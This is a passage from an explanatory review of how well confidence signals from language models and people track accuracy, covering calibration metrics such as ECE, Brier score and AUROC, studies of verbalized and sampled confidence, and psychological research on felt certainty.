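This happens because semantic confidence is the share of solutions that give the most common answer, while accuracy is how often that answer is right. Suppose that 30 of 50 solutions to a problem end in 72 and the other 20 contain slips that lead to other numbers. The semantic confidence is 60 percent, but if the most common answer to problems like this is almost always right, the accuracy is close to 100 percent. Reasoning makes the most common answer very reliable without making every solution agree with it. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the grade-school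 problems, but they were overconfident on the harder ones.

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of signal. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from post-trained and reasoning models, ten per prompt, and measured how often the answers to each prompt agreed on the final result. This agreement rate was well calibrated across model families, even on graduate-level science questions. Token-based scores and verbalized confidence were not well calibrated on the same answers.

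The two results are hard to compare directly. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, while Nakkiran and colleagues took the most common of many possible answers to an open question. Müller and colleagues also summarize their results mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, which can be high even when every group is underconfident. They also report calibration errors and plots, so their finding doesn't rest on the correlation alone. Still, agreement between reasoned answers is probably more reliable for ranking answers than as a literal probability, and anyone who needs the probability would need to test it on their own questions.

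### What models state when asked

Anyone can obtain a model's verbalized confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, in which 11 models gave answers and probabilities on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time.

The average hides errors in both directions, because models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, the larger Llama 3.1 model's stated confidence averaged 90 percent, but it got only 38 percent right. On SAT reading questions, the stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 averaged 76 percent, and it got 98 percent right.

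Michael and colleagues devised a test called LifeEval that varies the difficulty and keeps everything else the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability. On average, models stated 34 percent for the 1-year range, where the actual figure was about 10 percent, and 81 percent for the 20-year range, where it was 92 percent.

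Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, and they did much better on LifeEval. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for these five and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also rounded less, stating a multiple of five percent in 61 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the others. Heavy rounding makes a threshold less useful, since a user can't separate answers that all have a stated probability of 90 percent.

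Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues used another model to check answers for signs that they drew on the actual life tables. It found strong evidence in 50 percent of o3's answers and more than 70 percent of those by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude reasoning models showed almost none, yet their calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.06 were still lower than those of all the non-reasoning models. Reasoning models were unreliable on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96 percent confidence on average when asked about answers that were supposedly its own, although about half were deliberately false. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

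Small models can be far worse at stating their confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), their average verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and some replies contained no usable number.

How the question is asked also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above two thirds. The three measures barely agreed. The numbers had a correlation of 0.13 with the labels and a slightly negative correlation with the choices. About 87 percent of the stated numbers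 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in about a quarter of those cases.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence in an answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when the chat format presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Calibration was better in the second case, so a user can get a better-calibrated percentage by pasting the answer into a new question.

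A language model's stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's activations just after it had written an answer and found that they accounted for 38 percent of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. This does not show that the additional information in the activations makes the stated confidence more accurate.

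### Matching the signal to the task

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of the signals on the same 842 factual and maths questions, after adjusting each signal to fit earlier results. About 28 percent of the answers were right. The discrimination column shows the discrimination term from the breakdown of the Brier score, and higher values of this term are better.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
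|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence had the lowest calibration error because, after the adjustment, it stayed close to the overall share of right answers. But it was the least useful signal for telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among samples was the best signal overall, though it took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The models were small and came from one family, so the ranking may differ for other models, but Müller and colleagues also found agreement the most reliable signal in a much larger set of models.

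Repeated sampling is the first choice when errors have serious consequences, the answers are short enough to group by meaning, and there is time to generate ten or more of them. It suits names, numbers and choices better than essays. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because a consistent error gets high confidence. Müller and colleagues also point out that an ambiguous question can produce varied answers that are all reasonable, and that the grouping step can merge different answers or separate equivalent ones.

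Token probabilities make sense for a base model that answers multiple-choice questions, because they take little compute to obtain and are usually well calibrated. With a post-trained model, one should first plot their distribution, because no useful threshold exists if nearly every answer scores above 99 percent. Token probabilities are also misleading after written reasoning. Michael and colleagues explain that once the model has written that the answer is option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

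A user who has only a chat window and can get only one answer has to rely on verbalized confidence. It is best to ask a reasoning model, use the same wording every time, and expect the number to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. It is probably better not to use verbalized confidence with small models.

Probes suit an organization that runs its own model on many similar questions and already knows the right answers to several hundred of them. Probes take little compute to run, which makes up for the work of labelling when there are many questions. The labels should record whether each answer was right. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained their probes to predict whether a model's answers would agree with one another. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that even probes trained on correctness often track output consistency more closely than accuracy.

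## Measuring calibration and discrimination

Developers seldom publish figures on how good a confidence signal is, so anyone who relies on one has to measure it on their own questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, none of nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives calibration results. The measurement requires only the system's confidence on each question and whether its answer was right.

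### From answers to scores

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the set of questions, and the rules for leaving any out, before seeing results. The questions should resemble those the system will meet in use.
2. Record the system's confidence in each answer before anyone knows whether it is right.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong, and check a sample of the marks by hand.
4. Group the answers by confidence, and plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence.
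5. Compute the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC.

The third step matters because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. When Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic marks, they found five mistakes, all correct maths answers that the program had rejected because of their formatting.

The plot in the fourth step is a reliability diagram. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the idea to a 1920 table in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck compared six months of rain forecasts, grouped in steps of ten percentage points, with the share of days with rain.

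The ECE condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

The AUROC needs no groups. It compares every right answer with every wrong one, and a tie counts as half.

### One hundred open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence on problems with no known answer. On August 12, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It was to choose 50 little-known and 50 better-known conjectures, to each of which it assigned at least an even chance of its settling the question. It then gave a probability of success for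 each. Until September 1, it tried to prove or refute them all, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. The proofs also have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Thirteen of the 100 entries were not fair tests. Eight conjectures were no longer open when the model gave its probabilities, because it had solved two while drawing up the list and published work had settled six. Of the other 92, the model answered 11, but two of those answers worked only because the problem's wording left out a condition. In one case, setting a parameter to zero left an equation that every function satisfies. Khaitan and colleagues dropped these two problems and three others that did not state a clear true-or-false question. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87. Its average stated probability was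 0.617, so if it had been well calibrated, it would have solved about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average confidence | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

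The ECE weights each gap by the number of problems in its band:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513.

Because the model was overconfident in every band, this equals the difference between its average confidence and its success rate, apart from rounding.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, was 0.351. A forecaster who said 50 percent for every problem would have scored 0.25, and one who knew the overall success rate in advance and always said 10 percent would have scored 0.093. The model scored worse than both because it never assigned a probability below 50 percent, so each of the 78 unsolved problems added a squared error of at least 0.25, and most added more.

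For the AUROC, the 9 solved and 78 unsolved problems form 702 pairs. The solved problem had the higher probability in about 501 of them, counting each tie as half a pair, so the AUROC is 0.714.

The exclusions hardly affect the calibration error, which stays between 0.49 and 0.52 whether one counts all 100 conjectures, the 92 open ones or the final 87. The AUROC is more sensitive, falling to 0.66 if the two answers that exploited faulty wording count as successes.

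### Wrong probabilities that still rank problems

As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Suppose we divide every probability the model gave by six. The average falls from 0.617 to 0.103, which matches the share of problems solved, and the Brier score falls from 0.351 to 0.090. The AUROC remains 0.714 because the order is unchanged. Nobody could have known in August that six was the right divisor, but the example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. The model's probabilities were several times too high, but their order still carried some information.

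A mathematician with time for only a few problems needs them ranked by how likely the model is to solve them. Among the 17 problems where the model's confidence was at least 75 percent, it solved 4 (24 percent), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7 percent). But someone who took "80 percent" literally and expected a proof would have been disappointed more often than not. Khaitan and colleagues found that high confidence often reflected mathematical structure that the model could exploit, but also often reflected a plausible first step that it wrongly treated as most of a proof. The one problem it rated at 90 percent came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

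The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than for overconfidence. The nine successes were not independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. In an appendix, Khaitan and colleagues resampled the 92 open problems many times, keeping related ones together, and got a 95 percent interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight of the nine successes were also among the little-known conjectures, and the only success among the better-known ones had a stated probability of 50 percent, the lowest the model gave. They also do not report how the model divided its effort. If it spent more effort on the problems it rated highly, that alone could explain some of the ranking.

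The model was clearly overconfident on these problems, because the 95 percent interval for its success rate is 5.5 to 18.5 percent, well below 50 percent. Since the model chose only problems to which it gave at least a 50 percent chance, the result doesn't show how well calibrated it is at lower confidence. This selection doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a forecaster that is calibrated at every level of confidence remains calibrated when we keep only its forecasts of 50 percent or more. Khaitan and colleagues tested one model in one field, so other models may be more or less overconfident.

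### Murphy's decomposition

The first section split the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The meteorologist Allan Murphy derived this decomposition in 1973, and called the first two terms reliability and resolution. A much shorter derivation by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, compares three sets of forecasts for the same events:

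- the forecasts as stated
- corrected forecasts, in which each stated probability gives way to the frequency with which the event happened at that probability
- a constant forecast of the overall frequency.

If B stands for the Brier score, then

B(stated) = [B(stated) − B(corrected)] − [B(constant) − B(corrected)] + B(constant).

This identity holds for any three numbers because the added terms cancel. With the Brier score, the brackets have a simple form. For the cases with stated probability P, let f be the frequency of the event. The average penalty for these cases is (P − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra that proved the Brier score proper. Correction replaces P with f, leaving a penalty of f(1 − f), so the difference is (P − f)², the squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. If o is the overall frequency, the constant forecast has a penalty of (o − f)² + f(1 −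 f) on the same cases, which exceeds the corrected penalty by (o − f)². Averaged over all cases, the first difference is miscalibration and the second is discrimination. The last term, B(constant), is o(1 − o), the uncertainty in the events themselves.

For the conjectures, the five bands give

0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350.

The actual score was 0.351. The small difference arises because forecasts within a band vary slightly, and the calculation replaces them with the band's average.

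Nearly all of the model's penalty beyond the unavoidable 0.093 came from miscalibration. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate of its band would have given a score of 0.083, only 0.010 better than always saying 10 percent. The gain is small despite an AUROC of 0.714 because successes were rare. Even in the band where the model did best, it failed on five problems out of eight, so corrected forecasts would still have been low almost everywhere. The AUROC compares solved problems with unsolved ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

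A forecast does worse than always giving the base rate if its miscalibration exceeds its discrimination, as with the rain forecasts for Niamey in the first section. An error in one kind of situation can be enough to cause this. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which a forecaster faces six equally common situations, where the chance of an event is 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 percent. The forecaster states the correct chance in the first five and 100 percent in the last. Miscalibration is then 0.034 and discrimination 0.029, so the forecaster does worse than someone who always says 30 percent, the base rate.

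*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out another limitation of the discrimination term. Unlike the AUROC, it does not depend on whether the forecasts are in the right direction. A forecaster who says 0 percent before every wet day and 100 percent before every dry one gets the highest possible discrimination value, because the forecasts separate the days perfectly, but an AUROC of 0.

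### How the choice of groups changes the ECE

The ECE depends on how one groups the answers, because opposite errors within a group cancel. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 81 percent confidence, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 89 percent, of which 39 are right. If a single group covers 80 to 90 percent, its average confidence and accuracy are both 85 percent, so the ECE is zero. If that group is split at 85 percent, confidence and accuracy differ by 11 points in each new group, so the ECE is 0.11.

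Splitting groups can therefore raise the ECE but never lower it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows the effect for a model that picks answers from a fixed list. Its ECE was 0.133 with 5 groups of equal width, 0.143 with 10 and 0.156 with 20. Two corrected versions of the same confidences beat the original under all five grouping rules and always ranked in the same order, so the grouping did not affect the main conclusion.

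Closer comparisons can depend on how the predictions are grouped. In the last section's comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, which used 15 groups, verbalized confidence had a clearly lower ECE than the probe. With 10 groups, the two methods' ECEs were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

The ECE of verbalized confidence is especially sensitive to how answers are grouped, because models favour a few round numbers. On the MMLU test, GPT-5.2 mostly stated 90, 95 or 100 percent, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that its ECE differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 groups. When many answers share one value, a small shift in a boundary can move them all to another group. It may be better to give each value its own group.

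Averages over different kinds of question can hide more serious failures on some of them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each. Its median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.157, but its ECE was 0.538 on one of them, judging empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. On that task, 38 percent of the answers with at least 90 percent confidence were right, barely more than the 37 percent base rate Ibrahim and Zaki give. Opposite errors, like those on hard and easy questions in the last section, can even cancel in an overall ECE, so it is worth drawing a separate diagram for each important kind of question.

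### Apparent error in small samples

A perfectly calibrated system almost never has an ECE of zero. In a group of n answers with a true accuracy of a, chance makes the observed accuracy miss by about

0.8 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

on average. The ECE adds up the sizes of these misses and ignores their signs, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. With ten equal groups and accuracies near 70 percent, a calibrated system has an expected ECE of about 0.08 on 200 questions, 0.026 on 2,000 and 0.008 on 20,000. A reported ECE of 0.08 from 200 questions is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. The same calculation for the 87 conjectures gives about 0.08, far below the 0.513 that Khaitan and colleagues found.

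Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a model that was calibrated by construction and had confidences like those of a real image classifier. In a million simulated tests of 200 examples each, the usual ECE with 15 groups of equal width was consistently too large. They found that the bias is worst for well-calibrated models, so the ECE can understate how much a correction has helped. They also used the ECE to choose among three methods of correcting confidence for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched that of a more careful estimate of the error for only three of them.

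The estimator proposed by Roelofs and colleagues agreed with the careful estimate in seven cases. It puts equal numbers of answers in each group, which avoids nearly empty groups, and keeps adding groups as long as accuracy rises with confidence from each group to the next. This assumes that more confident answers are more accurate, which Roelofs and colleagues argue is reasonable for models trained in the usual way. The assumption is less safe for verbalized confidence.

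*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared several estimators of calibration error in simulations and advises against using any of them on very small samples. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the bias from grouping shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers, even with the best number of groups. Halving the bias therefore takes eight times as many answers and twice as many groups.

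Small groups inflate Murphy's terms too, since chance makes the frequencies in the groups differ both from the forecasts and from one another. Siegert describes a correction by Ferro and Fricker that subtracts roughly what chance adds. For the conjectures, the correction lowers the miscalibration term only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.261, but halves the discrimination term, from 0.010 to 0.005. This is another reason to treat the model's ranking ability as unproven.

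### Smoothing and confidence intervals

Making the groups ever finer would not solve the problem, even with unlimited data. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day in a place where it rains on half the days has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1 percent before each wet day and 49.9 percent before each dry one, each distinct forecast is off by 49.9 percentage points and the ECE rises to 0.499, although each forecast has changed by only 0.1 points.

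Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid such jumps by replacing groups with a weighted average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 80 percent, they use all the answers but give less weight to those with confidence further from 80. The weights follow a bell curve, whose width is called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 5 points, an answer at 85 percent has 61 percent of the weight of one at 80, and an answer at 90 percent has 14 percent. This gives a smooth curve instead of the separate points of a reliability diagram. Their summary measure, SmoothECE, smooths the errors (outcome minus confidence) in the same way and averages the absolute values of the smoothed errors. In the example, the confidences before wet and dry days are so close that the errors cancel, and the measure stays near zero.

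The bandwidth matters, as the number of groups did. If it is too small, chance variation and jumps return, and if it is too large, real errors in opposite directions cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose it from the data, smoothing more when the calibration error is large. They prove that if SmoothECE is, say, 0.03, some randomized adjustment would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated while moving them by no more than 0.03 on average. In their study of semantic confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the bandwidth at 0.05, which weakens the guarantee slightly but makes the results easier to compare with the ordinary ECE.

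Any of these scores should come with a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method randomly samples as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and computes the score, repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If questions are related, they should be sampled in groups, as Khaitan and colleagues did. The bootstrap measures random variation and does not remove the upward bias of the ECE.

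Intervals often show that the data do not establish a ranking. Before running their experiment, Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement among sampled answers would have the lowest ECE, followed by probes and then verbalized confidence. Over all their test questions, the ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036 respectively. The worst and best differed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Because this interval includes zero, the data did not establish a difference between the two, and the prediction failed.

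### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score affects model rankings. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. A quarter of the questions required picturing physical situations, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter recalling a particular word from a well-known text. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

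Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 83 percent right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76 percent right but had a slightly lower Brier score before rounding. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call it the best calibrated. Both models narrowly beat the human tester's Brier score.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. We can see what the stated confidence contributes by comparing each score with the uncertainty term, which is the score someone would get by always stating the overall accuracy as their confidence.

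| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

By this comparison, the human tester's confidence was the most informative of the four, and the tester had the lowest ECE of all the participants. The two models made up for their less informative confidence by getting more questions right. Smoothing also separates the two models more clearly than ordinary ECE does, with smoothed errors of 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

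The models beat the volunteer's Brier score by only 0.002, while their own scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. The test included only one volunteer, so it doesn't establish whether the models would beat people in general.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had given its overall accuracy as its probability on every question. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. It was severely overconfident about physical situations and remembered words, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. The better models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25 percent, the chance of a random guess among four options, but were right considerably more often, perhaps because the wrong options were easier to spot than the question writer intended.

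## Whether felt certainty tracks accuracy or only consistency

Calibration error and AUROC can show that a system's confidence is unreliable, but not what that confidence tracks. Felt certainty could track how likely an answer is to be right, or only how consistently a person or model would give it. The distinction often makes little difference, because someone who knows a subject gives the right answer every time, but it matters when a person or model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

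People are often wrong when they feel almost certain. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that each answer was right. About 1 percent of the answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been wrong, but 27 percent were. Even at odds of a million to one or more, about one answer in ten was wrong. The participants trusted their odds enough to stake money on them.

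Regular feedback seems to help people match their confidence to their accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, cites some evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly learn how their judgments turned out.

### Confidence in the common answer

In 1975 the psychologist Asher Koriat gave people pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages such as Yoruba and asked them to match the words with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They were right 58 percent of the time. Their confidence partly tracked their accuracy, which rose from 54 percent at the lowest confidence rating to 66 percent at the highest. They had never learned the words, so they could not have been remembering the answers.

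Koriat suspected that people were more confident in guesses they found more appealing. If particular sounds suggest particular meanings to nearly everyone, and real languages tend to fit those suggestions, then the most appealing guess is usually right. Testing whether confidence follows appeal or accuracy therefore requires questions for which the most popular answer is wrong.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, ran such a test with 41 students and 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them deliberately misleading. For each question, the students chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13. On the other 57, neither answer had a clear majority.

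On the questions that most students got right, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If we pair each student's right answers with their wrong ones and leave out ties, the right answer had the higher confidence in nearly three quarters of the pairs. On the 13 questions that most students got wrong, this share fell to 38 percent, so students tended to be less sure of their right answers than of their wrong ones. On questions with no clear majority, confidence had almost no connection with accuracy. The pattern was the same for the more and less knowledgeable halves of the group.

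The students answered every question twice, so Koriat could measure their consistency. Their confidence averaged 72.5 percent in answers they later repeated and 56.4 percent in answers they later changed. On the misleading questions, they repeated wrong answers more often than right ones and chose the wrong ones faster.

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains these results with a process like taking a poll. A person answering a question calls to mind several facts, associations and hunches, and chooses the answer that most of them favour. The more these considerations agree, the more confident the person is.

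Suppose a person choosing between two answers thinks of seven considerations, each with a 70 percent chance of favouring the wrong one. If the person goes with the majority, the choice will be wrong 87 percent of the time. On average, 74 percent of the considerations support the choice when it is wrong, and only 61 percent when it is right, so the person feels surer of the wrong answer. If each consideration instead has a 70 percent chance of favouring the right answer, the figures are the same with "right" and "wrong" exchanged. The person therefore cannot tell from how strongly the considerations agree which kind of question this is.

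On this account, confidence tracks reliability, or how likely a person is to make the same choice again, but researchers score it against whether the choice was correct. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in perceptual judgments, and Koriat (2024) still argues that confidence tracks the reliability of choices rather than directly tracking their accuracy.

On the misleading questions in the 2008 result, the students' confidence averaged 69 percent and their accuracy 23 percent. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koriat sorted the questions by how people had answered them, and even a calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on questions picked because most people got them wrong. (For the same reason, Dawid's tester may not pick days by whether they turned out dry.) The reversal in confidence is more informative. The minority who chose the right answer were not especially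 sure of it, as they should have been if people had some separate access to the truth.

### Confidence as a Bayesian probability

The main rival theory is the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, which holds that felt certainty is the posterior probability that the chosen answer is correct. Misleading questions do not refute it, because a Bayesian who has learned that a country's largest city is usually its capital will confidently give the wrong answer, Sydney, for Australia. Koriat acknowledges that the 2008 results also fit a theory by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, in which people learn how far they can rely on such cues. This theory predicts that their confidence will be roughly calibrated on typical questions but not on a set with unusually many exceptions.

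Perceptual experiments provide a more direct test, because the experimenter controls the evidence and can calculate the posterior. *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) found that the posterior accounted for people's confidence in both perceptual and knowledge-based decisions. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* (2021) also found reported confidence in line with Bayesian models. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015), the Bayesian account fit people's ratings far better than the alternatives when they rated their confidence after deciding, but when they did both at once, a simpler rule of thumb fit about half of the participants better.

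Other experiments count against the hypothesis. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) used two tasks in which a Bayesian must account for its own perceptual uncertainty in a specific way. People did account for their uncertainty, but simple rules described their confidence better than the Bayesian calculation did.

An experiment with only two options cannot distinguish confidence based on the posterior of the chosen option from confidence based on the gap between the two posteriors. If the posterior of the chosen option is 60 percent, the other must be 40, so the first number determines the gap. Li and Ma (2020) therefore used three options in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot, decided which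 cloud the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence.

Suppose the posteriors for three options are 60, 20 and 20 percent in one case and 60, 38 and 2 percent in another. Under the Bayesian hypothesis, confidence should be the same in both. But the gap between the two leading options, 40 points in the first case and 22 in the second, explained people's ratings better. This rule fit best in all three experiments, including one in which participants learned the right answer after every trial. Li and Ma suggest that confidence reflects the probability of having made the best available choice, even if that choice is probably wrong.

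People may also weigh the evidence unevenly. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people judged the average colour of eight shapes. A Bayesian would give each shape equal weight, but people's confidence depended too much on the shapes that conflicted with their choice.

*Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes the Bayesian confidence hypothesis as still the most prominent theory of confidence, and the dominant one for simple tasks, despite contrary evidence from more complex tasks. Human confidence clearly responds to uncertainty, but it often doesn't match the exact posterior probability. The Bayesian hypothesis and the competing theory both predict high confidence in an error that a person's evidence consistently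 supports, so the dispute matters less in practice than it may seem.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Researchers can test directly in language models whether training on the right answers produces a sense of accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The set included base and post-trained models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

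The datasets contained academic questions from MMLU-Pro, medical exam questions, and generated arithmetic problems. The academic and arithmetic questions each had versions with 4 and 10 options, which made five datasets in all. For testing, Yax and colleagues set aside whole topics instead of individual questions. For example, they trained models on medical topics such as surgery and pharmacology, then tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases.

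The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could read the probability of each option directly. They used the probability of the correct option as the model's accuracy on that question. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict this accuracy. The copy could no longer answer questions, so all its additional training went toward the prediction.

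Before training, the models' verbalized confidence correlated only 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had improved for every model on every dataset. However, the first figure comes from a percentage the model wrote and the second from a probe, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method, and the comparison does not show how much.

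### The same wrong answer 95 times in 100

Yax and colleagues next asked what the trained confidence was following. They compared it with output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated a model's answers are:

output consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, −Σ p log p. The result is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

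Suppose a model answers four questions 100 times each, and each question has four options.

| Right answers | Wrong answers, by option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 95, 2, 2 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

On the last question, the model is almost never right, but it is as consistent as on the first because it gives the same wrong answer 95 times. Semantic confidence would also be 95 percent on both questions.

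If a model's confidence follows consistency, a plot of confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where the model is nearly always right, falls where its answers vary, and rises again where it keeps choosing the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues found this curve for most models on the academic and medical questions. For one Qwen model on medical questions, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25 percent, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

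Training on accuracy can produce this result because consistent answers are usually right. Suppose that a model gives one answer 95 times in 100 on each of a large group of questions. On 90 percent of them its accuracy is 0.95, as in the first row of the table, and on the rest it is 0.01, as in the last. If nothing else separates the two kinds of question, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average accuracy:

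0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.86.

This confidence is calibrated over the whole group, like the forecast of 0.68 for the second toss of a coin from the box, but it is 85 points too high for the questions that the model reliably gets wrong. The calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them were of that kind, average accuracy would be 0.48, but confidence based on consistency would still be 0.86.

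### When the confidence does follow accuracy

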